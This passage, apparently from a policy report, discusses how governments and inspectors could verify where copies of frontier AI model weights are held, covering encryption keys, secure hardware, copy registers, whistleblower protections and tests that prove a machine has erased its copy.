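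Neither defence stops a person from carrying the weights out, since a terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. The SL5 draft requires encrypted drives for transfers above the cap, so guards would have to distinguish an authorised drive from a stolen one.

### Controlling the key instead of the file

A developer that encrypts its weights and releases the key only to approved machines still has to show that nobody else has the key. A key is even easier to hide than the weights, since a common type is only 32 bytes long, short enough to write on a piece of paper.

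Hardware can hold the key so that nobody ever sees it. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that countries could use this kind of protection to make verifiable commitments about a model's use, but calls securing weights against the strongest attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. Current chips have gaps. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor to keep their memory private. Existing chips also can't stop someone from combining several permitted operations to leak data.

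Scher and Thiergart mention a more speculative design that would keep a small part of the model, such as one of its layers, in a single monitored data centre. Other sites could hold the rest, but they would have to contact the central site for every answer. An inspector there would know about all use of the model without having to find every copy of the rest. The design would work only if the part kept at the central site were very hard to recreate, and nobody has shown how to ensure that.

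### Records and witnesses

Inspectors could use a complete list of stored copies, like the register in the EU's code of practice, to decide where to look. Because the developer writes the list, inspectors would have to compare it with other evidence, such as network logs, backup schedules and purchases of drives. These checks can expose careless omissions but probably not deliberately hidden copies.

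People may know about such a copy. Scher and Thiergart recommend protecting whistleblowers, with guaranteed asylum if necessary, and letting inspectors interview staff in neutral places. They rated both measures as highly feasible within a year because neither needs new technology. Workers exposed Microsoft's use of engineers in China, for example. But copying a file may take only one person, who would have good reason to keep quiet.

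### Proving that a machine has erased its copy

A developer that closes a site or moves a model will need to show that the old machines no longer hold the weights. India's central bank relied mostly on companies' own evidence that they had deleted payment data held abroad.

In a stronger test, the verifier fills the machine's memory with random data, then asks for all of it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a machine that returns every byte has no room left for the old file. Filling a server with 20 terabytes of storage would take about four and a half hours over a 10 gigabit per second connection.

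This method suits small devices with a known amount of memory. In a data centre, an inspector would have to find every disk and memory chip, including any that the owner had hidden. The machine would also have to be offline except for its link to the verifier. Otherwise, it could store the random data on another computer and keep the weights. Even a successful test shows only that one machine doesn't hold the weights, because the owner could have copied them elsewhere beforehand.

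The SL5 draft covers a different situation, in which a chip may wipe its own sensitive data when it detects tampering. That helps against a thief who opens the chip, but it doesn't prove to an outsider that the data was erased.

### How weights differ from personal data

In some ways weights are easier to control than personal data. A company may have millions of customer records spread across databases, emails and support tickets, as TikTok discovered with its helpdesk. The weights of a frontier model are a single large object, and only a few companies have them. Leaking 1% of a customer database harms 1% of the customers, whereas 1% of a model's weights is probably useless.

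Running the weights also requires costly hardware, such as the 16 chips needed for Kimi K2, while anyone can read a stolen medical record on a phone. This advantage may not last. Scher and Thiergart note that small models can already run on a laptop, and they think monitoring all consumer hardware would probably be infeasible if a dangerous model could run on it.

Once a complete copy of a model's weights has leaked, the developer can't cancel it the way a bank can cancel a stolen card number. The thief can use the weights without contacting the developer.

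Thiergart and colleagues want to protect a model's outputs and the research behind it as well as its weights, because a competitor could use the outputs or research to build a similar model without the weights. A developer could therefore keep every copy of its weights in one building and still have a competitor develop similar capabilities.

None of these measures work for open-weight models such as Kimi K2, so a government would have to decide before release whether a model is too dangerous to publish.
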